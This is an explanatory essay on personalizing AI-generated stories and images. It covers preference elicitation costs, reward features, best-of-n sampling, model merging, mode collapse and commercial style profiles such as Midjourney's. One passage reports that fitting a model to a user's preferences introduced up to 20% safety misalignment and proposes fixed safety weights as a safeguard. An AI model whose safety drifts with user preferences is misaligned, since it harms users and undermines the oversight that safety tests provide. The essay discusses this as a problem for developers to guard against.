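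Writing for the average user, without asking any questions, scored about 75.5 averaged over the four domains, above the reinforcement-learning system and only five points below CAPE. At least in this simulation, most of what a product can know about a new user therefore came from other people. Choosing each question based on earlier answers needed about one-sixth fewer questions than asking at random. Without the learned correlations between preferences, asking questions barely improved on writing for the average user.

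Bad questions can also make answers worse. Bose and colleagues cite a benchmark in which 29% of language models' attempts to elicit preferences led to answers that suited the user less than a generic answer did.

For fiction, the equivalent of CAPE's complete profiles would be a few hundred readers' judgments of the same varied set of stories. These would show, for instance, whether people who like strange endings also tend to like unreliable narrators. If they do, one comparison could reveal a reader's taste in both.

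### What the questions cost

The same arithmetic puts a lower limit on the effort. Telling eight equally likely types of reader apart takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If readers never slipped, three well-chosen comparisons would do it. With answers that are 75% reliable, each one carries at most

1 + 0.75 · log₂ 0.75 + 0.25 · log₂ 0.25 ≈ 0.19 bit

and 3 / 0.19 is about 16 comparisons.

The estimate of 16 pairs is optimistic because it assumes that every pair splits the remaining types evenly. Sixteen pairs also don't guarantee the right result. If two types disagree about eight of them, slips will make a reader of one type look like the other about 7% of the time, and there are seven other types that each reader could be mistaken for.

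An unusual taste takes more comparisons to identify. If only one reader in 64 shares it, a developer needs log₂ 64 = 6 bits to identify it, or about 32 comparisons. So the readers whom a pooled model serves worst must answer the most questions before a personalized model serves them better.

At an assumed four seconds a pair, 16 image comparisons take about a minute and 200 take 13 minutes, which is not much of a burden. Comparing stories takes longer than almost anyone will spend setting up a writing tool. Reading a pair of 1,000-word stories at 240 words a minute takes 8.3 minutes, so 16 pairs take two hours and 13 minutes, and the 32 pairs for the rare taste take nearly four and a half hours.

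The developer must also collect the comparisons that teach the network its features. If 200 raters each judge 30 pairs of such stories, they spend a total of 833 hours reading.

Cheaper signals exist, but each leaves something out:

| Signal | Extra effort for the reader | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| 16 pairs of 100-word excerpts | 13 minutes | Plot, pacing and endings |
| A written description of one's taste | A few minutes | Tastes the reader can't put into words or hasn't discovered |
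| Reading history | None | Why the reader picked a book, and whatever the reader never came across |
| Edits to generated stories | None beyond the edit | Faults too big to edit away, such as a dull plot |

Comparing excerpts instead of whole stories would save readers time. Even if excerpts lowered the reliability of answers from 75% to 65%, a reader would need about 46 pairs, which would take 38 minutes instead of more than two hours. But opening paragraphs can't reveal that someone loves a strange ending. A one-paragraph summary of each plot could fill part of that gap, though it wouldn't show the reader the prose.

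A written description works best as a starting point. Suppose that "I like bleak science fiction and hate twist endings" narrows the eight types down to two. One bit of uncertainty remains, which five or six comparisons can resolve in about 45 minutes. But people may describe the reader they would like to be, and a product that trusted those descriptions would send a lot of difficult modernist prose to people who want a thriller.

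Reading history corrects for that because it records what people actually picked up, but it also includes gifts, school reading and books abandoned after ten pages. Edits are more precise because they show which sentence a reader disliked and what they wanted instead. But edits come only after the product has written something worth fixing, and readers who dislike a whole story seldom rewrite it; they ask for another or leave.

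### How many stories repay the effort

The benefit side of the sum is easy to work out for P and S. With a perfect style profile, meaning a stored record of each user's taste, the 40% who admire P get P and rate it 10, and everyone else gets S and rates it 5. The mean is 7. If the profile picks the wrong story for a share e of each group, those admirers get S and lose 5 points, and the others get P and lose 3:

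mean rating = 7 − (0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 3) · e = 7 − 3.8e

The pooled choice, which gives everyone S, yields 5. The gain per story is therefore 2 − 3.8e, which falls to zero when the profile is wrong slightly more than half the time.

To compare this with what the reader gives up, we assume that the reader gets nothing out of the stories read during elicitation and could have spent the time reading stories like S. Reading sixteen pairs takes as long as reading 32 stories, so the reader loses 32 × 5 = 160 rating points. With sixteen pairs of 100-word excerpts, the loss is a tenth of that, or 16 points.

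| Share of wrong picks (e) | Mean rating | Gain per story | Stories that repay 16 full pairs | Stories that repay 16 pairs of excerpts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.00 | 2.00 | 80 | 8 |
| 0.1 | 6.62 | 1.62 | 99 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 5.86 | 0.86 | 187 | 19 |
| 0.5 | 5.10 | 0.10 | 1,600 | 160 |

Someone who asks for one story a week would need nearly two years to make up for reading the full pairs at e = 0.1, but only ten weeks with excerpts, if excerpts produce an equally good profile. If people enjoy the sample stories half as much as S, the numbers in the fourth column halve. Barreto and colleagues got 70% accuracy with ten comparisons, so a developer might expect an error rate of 0.3.

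Only admirers of P gain, which the average doesn't show. At e = 0.1, they gain 4.5 points per story, which makes up for the time spent on the full pairs after 36 stories. Everyone else would have got S anyway, so they spend two hours answering questions and then lose 0.3 points per story to mistakes. A compulsory questionnaire therefore makes 60% of readers worse off. It makes more sense to give everyone S at first, occasionally offer P beside it, and ask further questions only of readers who choose P.

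When the developer already knows which difference between readers matters, a single question can be enough. At a choice sharpness of 1, one comparison between P and S places nearly every reader correctly. The long questionnaires are for readers who may differ in several ways at once.

### Unusual readers and safety

The choice of method matters most when readers strongly disagree. In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong and colleagues compared eight personalization methods on three preference datasets and found that results differed by up to 36% between methods when users strongly disagreed. So a developer can't assume that a method that handles mild disagreements well will also do well on works like P.

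They also argue that average accuracy is too narrow a measure, and include fairness to people with minority views in their evaluation. If a method correctly predicts 80% of choices for nine readers in ten and 45% for the tenth, its average is 76.5%, which doesn't show that it does worse than a coin toss for one reader in ten. Methods that start a new reader at the population's average taste carry this risk by design. They make fewer badly wrong predictions about ordinary readers, but take longer to learn an unusual reader's taste.

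The third finding is that personalization introduced up to 20% safety misalignment, so a model fitted to someone's preferences may become less safe as well as better liked. For example, if a reader consistently picks the grimmer of two horror stories, a model trained on those choices could come to favour cruelty even in response to requests that have nothing to do with horror.

Reward features offer a partial safeguard. Barreto and colleagues point out that a developer can add hand-made features for agreed standards such as safety. If the developer also fixes the weights on those features, a reader's choices can't change them, although the learned features may still overlap with the hand-made ones. The developer would have to run the same safety tests on a range of fitted profiles, including extreme ones, because testing only with average weights would miss failures that appear only for some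 profiles.

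## Making one generator serve different readers

A record that a reader likes strange endings is of no use if the generator still writes conventional ones. A developer can describe the taste in the prompt, use the reader's reward model to pick among several generated candidates, train the generator to take a taste as input, or merge separately tuned models. These options are listed roughly in order of increasing cost to the developer, although picking among candidates adds a cost to every request.

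### Describing the taste in the prompt

A line describing the reader's taste, such as "bleak science fiction, no twist endings", takes almost no effort to write, and the reader can change it at any time. If a product has the reader's ratings instead of a description, it can include them in the prompt and let the model infer what the reader likes.

*PREFINE* (Ueda and Takayanagi, 2025) makes more use of the ratings. A language model first describes the reader as a psychologist might. It then plays that reader, writes three to five personal criteria for a good story, scores a draft against them and suggests changes. A model with a separate prompt revises the draft, and the cycle repeats up to seven times. In the main experiments, Llama 3.3 70B filled every role without retraining.

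Fourteen graduate students tested PREFINE. Each rated four film synopses, explained the ratings, and then ranked three versions of each of four new synopses. PREFINE's versions had an average rank of 1.35, where 1 is best. Versions revised against fixed criteria, such as coherence and surprise, averaged 1.98, and versions written with the student's ratings in the prompt averaged 2.67. Both kinds of revision ran for the same number of rounds, so PREFINE's personal criteria probably explain its lead over the fixed criteria. The versions written with ratings in the prompt were never revised, which may explain part of their lower rank.

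The students judged by their own taste, but there were only 14 of them, and the texts were short. The other results come from language models acting as judges. On longer plots, one such judge preferred PREFINE's version to the one with pasted history 67% of the time. This is much weaker evidence than the students' rankings, because the same judge had predicted real readers' choices only 63% of the time in a separate check, and its record of each reader was a single earlier choice.

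### Picking from several candidates

A product can also use best-of-n sampling, which generates n candidates, scores them with the reader's reward model and shows only the highest-scoring one. This leaves the generator unchanged but takes n times as much compute per request.

The benefit depends on how much the candidates differ in the reader's eyes. Suppose their values to the reader follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, and the reward model's scores have a correlation of ρ with those values. Compared with a random candidate, the reader then gains on average

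gain = ρ · s · m(n)

where m(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.42 for n = 8 and 2.34 for n = 64. If s is 2 rating points and ρ is 0.5, picking the best of eight adds 1.4 points. If the candidates are nearly identical, with an s of 0.2, it adds 0.14 points, and picking the best of 64 adds only 0.23.

Rare kinds of story cause the same difficulty. In an earlier example, heavy tuning cut P's share of the output to 4.8%. A batch of eight candidates from that model has a 33% chance of including P, and a developer would need 61 candidates for a 95% chance. In another example, strange endings made up 0.7% of the output, so a 95% chance of getting one would take 427 candidates. Large batches also make it more likely that the selected output is one the reward model wrongly scored high.

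### Training the generator to take a taste as input

A developer can do more of the work in advance. At each training step, the developer draws a taste at random and gives it to the generator along with the prompt, either as a written description or as a list of weights. The reward for the output then comes from that taste. With reward features φ and reader weights w, the best policy is

q(y | w) = p(y) · exp(w · φ(y)/λ) / Z(w)

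This is the familiar formula for the best policy, with a reward that depends on the reader. If the starting model writes P and S equally often and λ is 1, the trained generator writes P 99.3% of the time for admirers and 4.7% of the time for others. If the starting model writes P only 0.7% of the time, the trained generator writes it 51% of the time for admirers.

A model trained once can serve new readers, as long as their tastes resemble those in training. *StoryLens* (Cui, Mei et al., 2026) trained a nine-billion-parameter model to rewrite chapters of existing novels for a written reader profile. Gemini 3.1 Pro condensed reviews by 780 Goodreads users into profiles covering plot, characters, language, worldview and theme. Gemini also wrote five versions of each chapter for different profiles. *StoryLens* ranked the versions by their fit to each profile, trained a reward model on the rankings,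 and used it to tune the rewriting model.

A separate model-based judge scored the tuned model 7.78 for fit to the reader, compared with 7.69 for Gemini 3.1 Pro prompted with the same profile. This small gap suggests that a capable model with a good prompt does nearly as well, although the smaller tuned model may be cheaper to run.

The human evidence is a pilot study with ten participants and eight books, which the team ran before building its writer. Average satisfaction was 3.43 for the original text, 3.51 for rewrites that only adapted the style, and 4.27 for rewrites that also added detail consistent with the earlier story. No version added detail without tailoring it to the reader's taste, so the participants may simply have liked more detailed scenes.

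In a sample rewrite of *Robinson Crusoe* for a reader interested in trade, Crusoe's wrecked ship becomes "a repository of capital", and capsizing his raft would be "a catastrophic loss of equity". Cui and colleagues present this as a success because it fits Crusoe's history as a plantation owner, but it also reads like a parody of the reader's interests.

### Merging separately tuned models

Instead of training one generator on many tastes, a developer can tune several copies of a model, each for a single quality, and average their parameters in proportions that suit the reader. Earlier merging methods required someone to supply the proportions. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, infer them from a reader's choices between pairs of outputs. (This is a different team from the one behind MiCRo.)

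For stories, they built a library of 16 experts, each a small set of extra parameters attached to the same three-billion-parameter model and trained to maximize one score. Five scores, including length and reading difficulty, are calculated directly from the text. A language model assigns the other 11, including surprise, coherence, imagery and quality of dialogue.

The method, Bayesian Pairwise Merging, then works as follows:

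1. The reader chooses between two stories, A and B.
2. The system subtracts B's 16 standardized scores from A's and divides the differences by the largest one, ignoring its sign. The resulting list, d, shows which qualities A has more of.
3. It assumes that the reader has 16 weights, w, which can't be negative and add up to one, and that P(reader picks A) = σ(w · d / τ). A small τ means that the reader rarely slips.
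4. It uses Bayes' rule to work out how plausible each set of weights is after all the reader's choices. This is the posterior distribution, and its mean supplies the merging weights.
5. It adds up the experts' parameters in those proportions: merged model = w₁ · θ₁ + w₂ · θ₂ + … + w₁₆ · θ₁₆.

Suppose there are two experts, one for imagery and one for clarity. Every split of weight between them is equally likely at first, and τ is 0.5. A reader compares two stories, one stronger in imagery and the other stronger in clarity by the same amount, and picks the one with more imagery. That choice moves the merging weights from 50–50 to about 64–36 in favor of imagery. A reader who has made no choices gets the equal-weight merge, and no reader needs a separate training run.

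In the story experiment, a language model played seven readers. Six of these readers had a written description, including a literary magazine's fiction editor, a publisher of genre fiction and a children's librarian. The seventh had none. The readers chose between stories by the experts and by various merges, and the team kept only choices that stayed the same when the two stories swapped places. The same readers then judged new stories for 500 prompts. The table gives the share of decided comparisons that the personalized merge won.

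| Personalized merge against | After 100 choices | After 500 choices |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight merge | 64.3% | 76.1% |
| Best of eight from the equal-weight merge | 56.8% | 67.1% |
| Equal-weight merge with written principles in its prompt | 44.0% | 52.6% |
| Separate DPO model for each reader | 36.1% | 49.0% |
| Merge with weights fitted without a prior | 43.4% | 46.3% |

Merging adapts the stories to the simulated reader, and more choices help. It also beats picking from eight candidates generated by one model with fixed weights. In a variant of the experiment where explicit scoring rules defined the readers, the merge's advantage over best-of-eight was smallest for the reader who wanted very short stories with surprise and imagery, at 59.5% after 500 choices compared with 65.9% to 81.9% for the other four. Perhaps candidates from one model already vary enough in length for picking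 to work.

But a method that needs much less compute did better with 100 choices. Another language model summarized the same choices as principles, which the team put in the equal-weight merge's prompt. The simulated readers preferred those stories in 56% of decided comparisons. Tuning a separate model for each reader did better still, but it required a training run per reader.

Bayesian averaging didn't improve the stories either, since weights fitted to the choices alone won more often. Averaging probably keeps the weights closer to equal, which makes them steadier when there are few choices but less distinctive. Another method, which allowed negative weights, won about two-thirds of its comparisons with the Bayesian merge. Negative weights can represent a dislike, though that method also combined the experts differently.

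The personalized models served opposite tastes. Shen and colleagues compared stories of similar length from the librarian's model and the literary editor's model. The librarian's model won 54 of 55 decided comparisons when the simulated librarian judged, but 5 of 49 when the simulated editor judged.

In the story experiment, the same language model made the choices and graded the results, so the experiment shows that merging can follow a consistent judge's preferences. No human reader judged any of the stories. In the only human check, one of the researchers chose between image captions while following two assigned descriptions. Real readers are less consistent, and a reader would need about 14 hours to read 100 pairs of 1,000-word stories. Shen and colleagues report gains from as few as ten choices, but in their simulations the range of plausible weights was, on average, no narrower after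 25 choices than before the first.

Averaging parameters also produces one model somewhere between the experts, which may not suit a reader with two distinct tastes. Someone who likes both terse thrillers and ornate fantasy would probably get a blend every time. It would be better to keep two sets of weights for that reader and choose one for each story.

### Keeping a range to choose from

Whichever method a developer uses, the generator must still be able to write what the reader wants. Verbalized sampling, the prompting method that Zhang, Yu and colleagues used to recover about two-thirds of Tülu 3's original variety, helps with a finished model. The prompt asks for, say, five stories with the probability of each, instead of a single story. A model that favours typical answers tends to answer a request for one story with a familiar one, but its typical answer to a request for several is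 a spread of stories closer to what it learned in pretraining. On creative-writing tasks, the method raised measured diversity to between 1.6 and 2.1 times that of an ordinary prompt.

The method works well with a personal reward model because it can supply the varied candidates that best-of-n sampling needs. For long stories, a developer could ask the generator for five premises with probabilities, score them, and have it write only the highest-scoring one in full.

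Prompting probably can't restore all the variety that training removed. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) prompted released Qwen and Llama models for several stories at once, with an instruction to make them differ. This resembles verbalized sampling, except that the models didn't output probabilities. It increased variety but left it below that of the base models. With ordinary prompts, story variety increased with model size among base models but decreased with size among tuned models.

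Their own remedy, annotation-anchored training, starts in pretraining. It separates what a text is about from how the model writes it:

P(y | x) = sum over z of R(z | x) · Q(y | x, z)

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, and z is a short list of tags such as topic, setting, location and characters. R gives the probability of each list of tags, and Q gives the probability of the response given those tags. Ordinary fine-tuning changes both, so training on a narrow set of example answers narrows the model's choice of subjects. Springer and colleagues try to keep the pretrained R and change only Q.

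A language model tags passages of the pretraining text, and a new model learns to write the tags before each passage. During fine-tuning, each example contains a prompt, tags and a response, but errors on the tags don't count towards the loss, except in 0.3% of examples to keep the format stable. The model therefore learns to respond well to given tags without learning to prefer the tags in the fine-tuning data. When someone asks for a story, the model writes tags and then a story that follows them. The product hides the tags from the reader.

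To test the method, the team asked models for stories beginning "Once upon a time". A language model labelled each story's genre, location, main character and five other attributes with one word each. The table gives the average entropy of the labels, which is higher when the labels vary more.

| Model size | Base model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Annotation-anchored training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 8.24 | 6.86 | 7.87 |
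| 1 billion | 8.47 | 6.64 | 7.67 |
| 2.5 billion | 8.56 | 6.88 | 8.30 |

At the largest model size, the method recovered about 85% of the lost variety. Most of the benefit disappeared if the model skipped the tags while writing or if its pretraining data had no tags, so a developer can't simply add the method to a finished model. In a separate test, the team fine-tuned models on stories that covered either a few topics or many. Ordinary models wrote more varied stories when the fine-tuning data was more varied, while the variety of anchored models' stories depended much less on that data.

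A language model also judged quality and found the anchored stories more diverse at the same level of quality. The published samples are less reassuring. Ordinary fine-tuning produced a story about a girl with "a heart as vast as the ocean", which is dull but competent. One of the anchored stories opened in a world where "the crime rate had soared" and the medical field had suffered an alarming decline. Larger models would probably write better prose, but the largest model tested had 2.5 billion parameters, and the tests did not include preference tuning, which could narrow the output again.

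The tags could also work as controls. A product could fill in some of them from a reader's profile and let the model fill in the rest. The tags in these experiments mostly describe subject matter, so serving P's admirers would require another tag for the kind of ending.

### Offering a set

A product can avoid profiles by offering several works and letting the reader choose. If everyone sees both P and S and picks the one they value more, the mean rating is 7, compared with 5 for S alone. A perfect profile would give the same mean, but here readers don't have to answer any questions in advance. At a choice sharpness of 1, the mean is 6.9.

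The works in the set have to suit different readers. If a pooled model ranks S first, a close paraphrase of S second and P third, showing its top two gives readers the same story twice and a mean rating of 5. A better method uses several reward functions, such as the heads for different groups. It scores each possible set by taking each group's rating of its favourite work in the set and averaging these ratings, weighted by group size. The developer can build the set one work at a time, always adding the work that raises this average most. A standard result in optimization guarantees that, if ratings are non-negative, this procedure reaches at least 63% of the best possible average. The developer still needs a model of the distribution of readers, but doesn't need to know which reader is asking.

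Readers have to spend time on the whole set. They can compare four images in a few seconds, but reading P and S, at 1,000 words each, takes as long as reading two stories like S, which would be worth 10 points in total. P and S together are worth 10.2 points on average if both count, but only 7 if the reader gets nothing from the one they like less. Offering a pair of full stories is therefore hardly worthwhile.

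It is better to offer the reader two 100-word openings. The reader then chooses one story to finish, reading 1,100 words in all, which gives about 6.4 points per 1,000 words if the openings are enough to choose the right story. They won't be if the stories differ only in their endings. A short label such as "strange, unresolved ending" would help, though it would give away a little of the story.

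The product can also record each pick as a comparison, gradually building a profile from choices the reader would have made anyway. If a reader chooses P twice, the product can start offering more stories like P.

### Whether following a taste narrows it

A generator that follows a recorded taste may reinforce it by showing readers less and less of what they don't already like. For example, one simulated reader in *The Missing Coefficients* wants stories about wrongdoing to end in repair rather than punishment, even when the story of punishment is just as good. A generator tuned to this preference would keep confirming a moral outlook that fiction could otherwise challenge.

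A wrong record of a reader's taste can also be self-confirming. If a product lists someone who admires P as preferring S, it shows that person only stories like S. The reader finds them acceptable and rates them 5, and those ratings don't reveal the mistake.

How much a profile narrows a reader's choices depends on what you compare it with. A pooled generator that always writes S gives everyone the same narrow selection, while a profile at least introduces P's admirers to P. But a profile could be a loss compared with browsing in a library, where readers keep coming across books that nobody selected for them.

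A developer can reserve a share of the output for exploration, meaning stories that the profile wouldn't have chosen. If that share is one story in ten, the mean rating falls from 7 to 6.62 even with a perfect profile. But an admirer of P whose profile is wrong has an 88% chance of seeing P within 20 stories, and the product can correct the profile once that reader responds. Without exploration, that reader would keep losing five points on every story.

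Exploring with the favourites of other groups makes more sense than exploring with random stories, many of which would suit nobody. Preferably, the reader would see one of these favourites beside the expected story instead of in its place. The amount of exploration can depend on how much is known about the reader's taste. With Bayesian Pairwise Merging, for example, a developer could draw a different set of weights from the posterior for each story instead of always using the average. This technique, called Thompson sampling, explores widely when many tastes remain plausible and less as evidence builds up.

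Exploration is better at keeping the range of stories a reader is offered from narrowing than at preventing flattery. If the product learns only from a reader's immediate reactions, it will stop offering difficult stories after one gets a low rating. Readers come to value some books more over time and soon forget others they enjoyed, so the product could ask for a second rating a month later and give it more weight than the first.

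## Style profiles in commercial image and writing tools

In June 2024, the commercial image generator Midjourney began storing individual users' tastes in style profiles. A prompt such as "a cat in a field of poppies" doesn't specify the light, colours or composition, so the model has to fill them in. Until then, it had done this the same way for everyone. According to the company, as reported in The Decoder's *Midjourney's new personalized image feature lets you generate images*, the results generally reflected the combined preferences and biases of the Midjourney community, which is very nearly a consensus reader. With the new feature, the individual user's style profile would fill in these details instead.

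### Ranked pairs and moodboards

In 2024, Midjourney users built a profile by comparing pairs of images on its website or liking images on its Explore page. After 200 ratings or likes, a user could add "--p" to a prompt to apply the profile. According to Midjourney's *Personalization*, a help page from that period, a setting called stylize controlled how strongly the profile affected the image. It ranged from 0 to 1,000 and defaulted to 100. Every user also had a short code, which anyone could use to generate images with that user's profile.

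In December 2024, Midjourney began letting each user keep several profiles and said that setup was now up to five times faster. The counts below come from Midjourney's *Profiles and Moodboards*, and the times assume four seconds per rating.

| Ratings | Midjourney's claim | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | Enough to start | Under 3 minutes |
| 200 | Profile should be fairly stable | 13 minutes |
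| 2,000 | Still improves the results | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 10,000 | No longer needed in practice | 11 hours |

A profile is stable when further ratings hardly change it, but a stable profile can still be wrong. Someone who hurries through the pairs and always clicks the brighter image would get a very stable profile of a taste they don't have. Midjourney gave no measure of accuracy or satisfaction with these counts, so they measure how much work the company asks of users but not how much users benefit from it.

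Although Midjourney emphasizes speed, keeping several profiles also lets someone with two distinct tastes pick a profile for each image instead of always getting a blend, or select both at once. *Introducing personalization on mobile!* (2025), from niji・journey, the anime image service that Midjourney develops with Spellbrush, shows images of cats drinking tea made with one profile, with another, and with both together.

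The same update introduced moodboards, which are collections of images that the user uploads, links to or picks from their own earlier generations. The Decoder's *Midjourney adds faster model customization and mood board support* shows one made of 1970s holiday photographs. A moodboard is quick to make and can capture a look that few users could describe. But unlike ranked pairs, which each include a rejected image, it contains only images the user chose, so it provides no direct evidence of what they dislike.

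A moodboard may also reflect little of the user's own taste. A designer can fill one with a client's brand images, and Midjourney suggested using the new features for separate projects and for work with other people. Such a profile describes a job, and it would mislead a developer who treated it as evidence of the designer's preferences as a viewer.

Midjourney does not explain in these announcements or help pages how it applies a profile. It could turn the ratings into a list of numbers that the generator receives along with the prompt, attach a small set of extra parameters for each user, or generate extra candidates and keep the ones that score best. A strength setting like stylize could work with any of these. The pages also don't report any measured gain in satisfaction for the average user or for people with unusual tastes.

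### From an option to a condition of entry

Midjourney released its V7 model on April 3, 2025. According to The Decoder, personalization was on by default for the first time, and users of the test version had to choose between images in 200 random pairs before they could generate anything. Midjourney considers a profile fairly stable after 200 choices.

Pictures are much quicker to judge than stories, so a compulsory questionnaire takes fairly little of Midjourney users' time. It also brings in ratings from people who would never have volunteered, so Midjourney's data should represent its customers better than ratings from enthusiasts alone. But people who must click 200 times to get access have a reason to click carelessly.

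In 2026 Midjourney replaced the pairs with a list of images that users scroll through, clicking the ones they like. Midjourney's *Personalization and Web Updates* claims that this is faster, more accurate and more fun, and that it spares users the anxiety of one-on-one comparisons, but offers no figures. The list could be more efficient, because picking one image out of eight can reveal up to three bits of information, against one bit for a choice between two. But a user who scrolls past an image may have rejected it or never noticed it.

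V8 relied on profiles even more heavily. When Midjourney opened it for testing on March 17, 2026, the default look was unfinished, and the company urged people to use their personalization and even turn stylize up to the maximum. Existing V7 profiles worked with the new model. Moodboards did too, but in that first version a job with a moodboard took four times as long and cost four times as much as a regular job, according to Midjourney's *V8 Alpha*.

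V8.1 followed on April 30. According to Midjourney's help page *Version*, users must unlock a "Global V7/V8" profile, their main ranking profile, before they can use V8.1. When V8.1 became the default model in June, Midjourney said personalization remained consistent with V7. The main V7 profile also works with V8.2, released on July 24, according to Midjourney's *Using the Website*.

The same profile still works after a change of model, which is useful to anyone who has spent hours on ratings. This also suggests that Midjourney stores more than adjustments to one network. It may keep the ratings and refit the profile for each model, or describe taste in a form that several models can use.

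Midjourney claims in *Version 8.2* that the model understands personal taste "much better", especially for people with a great many ratings, and that new profiles draw on a larger and improved pool of images. Midjourney published no test of the first claim, but if it is true, the point at which further ratings stop helping may have moved since 2024.

More recent changes let users choose among options while making an image instead of relying only on a stored record. According to Releasebot's *Midjourney Release Notes* (2026), which copies the company's announcements, a draft mode added in June makes 24 rough images using half the computing time of a standard job. The user picks which ones to develop and can ask for a different random style in each. In September, Midjourney's experimental website began to preview a prompt in several styles before the user generates the image. By October 1 it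 could also preview profiles, so the user can see whether one helps with a particular picture.

### 5,445 ratings

Gwern Branwen, an essayist who writes about machine learning, gave a detailed outside account of the early system. Posting as gwern while V6 was current, he reported making 5,445 ratings in about a week, which is six hours of work at four seconds each. He could definitely see the difference, and he found the profile helpful for avoiding what he calls the "Midjourney look", with its vivid, varied colours and single figure in the middle of the frame. But he felt he got very little from the ratings after about the first 400.

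Gwern blames the choice of images. Many were malformed, most looked alike, and the same ones kept coming back. Yet the two images in each pair usually differed in every way, so if a user prefers an abstract painting to a photograph of a swimsuit model, the reason could be the medium, the subject or the colours. Gwern had also rejected swimsuit models so often that the system should have been able to predict his answer, but it kept showing them. A choice that can be predicted with 95% confidence carries less than 0.29 bits of information, compared with one bit for an even chance. He guesses that 50 well-chosen comparisons might work better than 1,500 of those he was given.

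The complaint about predictable pairs is sound, though a pair that merely leaves the user torn is no better. His advice to make the images as similar as possible, except in style, is a little too strict. A pair that differs in ten ways gives some evidence about all ten, and a regression can separate them given enough combinations. Matched pairs help most when one strong dislike would otherwise determine the user's choice, as it did with the swimsuits.

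Gwern suspected that the system was serving Midjourney's own ranking tasks more than his personalization. This is plausible because the company uses ratings for both. In its *V8.1 Updates*, Midjourney thanks users for ratings that are helping to improve V8.2, the shared model. Showing the same images to many people, including those whose answers are easy to guess, helps the company learn what a population likes, but most of those questions add little to one person's profile.

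The people who replied to Gwern disagreed about the results. One had ranked about 2,000 images and thought most of them were poor, but still found that his profile captured some of his key tastes, including narrative detail. Another regretted spending 90 minutes on a profile. These are impressions from a few keen users of an old version, and none describes a blind comparison.

Profiles have codes that other people can use, so a blind test would be easy to run. A user could generate images from the same prompts with their own profile, a stranger's profile and no profile, have someone hide the labels, and pick favourites. The stranger's profile is an important control because any profile might beat the default just by getting away from the Midjourney look. That would show that people want variety, but not that the system had learned anyone's taste. If the user's own profile beat the stranger's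 in at least 27 of 40 comparisons, the result would be unlikely to be luck, which would produce it only about 2% of the time.

Gwern also objects that ratings reward glossy, well-made but unoriginal images. He had to make an effort not to click on them, and the effort grew as he got tired. A profile built from one person's quick ratings can therefore still inherit some of the crowd's taste. Gwern would rather have a model whose best image out of 100 is outstanding than one that wins most single comparisons.

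An invented example shows how far these aims can diverge. Suppose one model's images are worth 7 to a user on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and a more erratic model's are worth 6, with a standard deviation of 2. If the values follow a bell curve, the steady model wins about 69% of single comparisons. But the best of four images from the erratic model is worth 8.1 on average, against 7.5 from the steady one. With 24 images, the averages are 9.9 and 8.0. Someone who keeps only the best of a large batch should therefore prefer the erratic model, even though it loses most single comparisons, while someone who takes the first image should prefer the steady one.

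### A writer's voice and a reader's taste

Writing tools also store information about their users, but seldom their taste in reading. OpenAI added custom instructions to ChatGPT in July 2023. Users write what the model should know about them and how it should respond, and ChatGPT applies this to later conversations. In February 2024 OpenAI began testing memory, which saves details from conversations, and in April 2025 it let ChatGPT draw more broadly on past chats. Google added a list of saved information to Gemini in November 2024 and let it recall earlier chats in February 2025.

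Anthropic introduced styles for Claude in November 2024. Users could select a preset style, such as formal or concise, or have Claude create a new one from a description or from writing samples they uploaded.

Sudowrite, a program for fiction writers, keeps a "story bible" for each project, with entries for characters, plot and style. Muse, Sudowrite's own fiction model, was released in 2025 and can imitate a passage the writer supplies.

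A writing sample normally records a person's voice, meaning the habits of their own prose, such as sentence length, favourite words and how much they explain. Voice can differ greatly from taste, meaning which works a person would choose to read. An accountant who writes short, dry emails may love long gothic novels, but a system that learned from the emails would write short, dry ghost stories. Many novelists also enjoy books that they could never have written and wouldn't want to write.

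A sample also doesn't include the alternatives a person rejected. It shows what they produced, which depends on skill, the occasion and the employer's house style as well as on preference. Someone who admires the polarizing story P may write in the same plain style as someone who prefers the safe story S, and no analysis of their sentences would reveal that the first reader wants a strange ending.

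The same upload box can record a reader's taste if they instead paste in pages from books they like, such as three favourite novels, to make something like a moodboard for prose. The sample will still capture sentence style better than plot, since a few pages rarely show how a book ends.

| Feature | What the user supplies | What it mainly records |
|---|---|---|
| Midjourney ranking profile | Choices among images | Taste as a viewer |
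| Midjourney moodboard | A collection of images | Taste, or the look of a project |
| Custom instructions (ChatGPT), saved information (Gemini) | Written statements | Facts about the user and how they want to be answered |
| Memory of past chats (ChatGPT, Gemini) | Nothing beyond ordinary use | Facts, interests and habits |
| Custom style (Claude) | A sample or a description | Usually the user's voice |
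| Style entry or sample passage (Sudowrite) | A description or a passage of prose | The voice of a book |

Custom instructions can include a user's taste in fiction if the user thinks to state it. More often they contain something like "be brief and skip the introduction", which suits answering a tax question but not writing a ghost story. Memory carries a similar risk. If it includes the fact that the user is a vegetarian nurse, the next story may well be about a vegetarian nurse when the user may have wanted to read about someone else.

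The person who sets the style in Sudowrite usually isn't the final reader. A novelist wants a new chapter to match the last one, whatever the novelist likes to read, so a style profile should record the novelist's writing voice. But a sample of the novelist's prose contains no information about the tastes of the people who will buy the book. Someone who asks an assistant for a bedtime story is the final reader, and the story doesn't need to sound like their own writing.

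Short samples may not capture a voice well. In an experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues, expert readers judged imitations of famous authors much more favorably when the models were fine-tuned on each author's complete works than when they were given 20 sample passages in the prompt. Newer models may need fewer examples, but a company that claims to match a user's style from a page or two needs evidence that it can.

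### Inspecting, moving and doing without a profile

Users can most easily check the profiles they write themselves. Custom instructions and saved information are plain text, so users can read them, correct them and paste them into a competitor's product. Users can also review and delete the individual memories that ChatGPT saves. But when OpenAI extended memory to past chats in 2025, it provided no complete, editable list of what the model might infer from them, which makes a wrong guess about a user's taste harder to correct.

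A moodboard is nearly as open as text, because its contents are visible images. Midjourney's *Moodboards* explains that users can add or remove images and that each revision gets a new code. Old codes continue to work, even after the user deletes the board. This protects people who depend on a style for a long project, but it also means that deleting a board doesn't withdraw a code its owner has already shared. The release notes of October 2026 mention private moodboards, whose codes other people can't use.

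Ranking profiles are the most opaque. A user can name one, see all the images made with it and add more ratings, but Midjourney does not describe any way to read what it contains. Somebody who gets too many blue pictures can lower stylize, which weakens everything the profile does, or start a new profile, but they can't lower the preference for blue alone. A profile's code lets other Midjourney users apply it but does not work in another company's generator.

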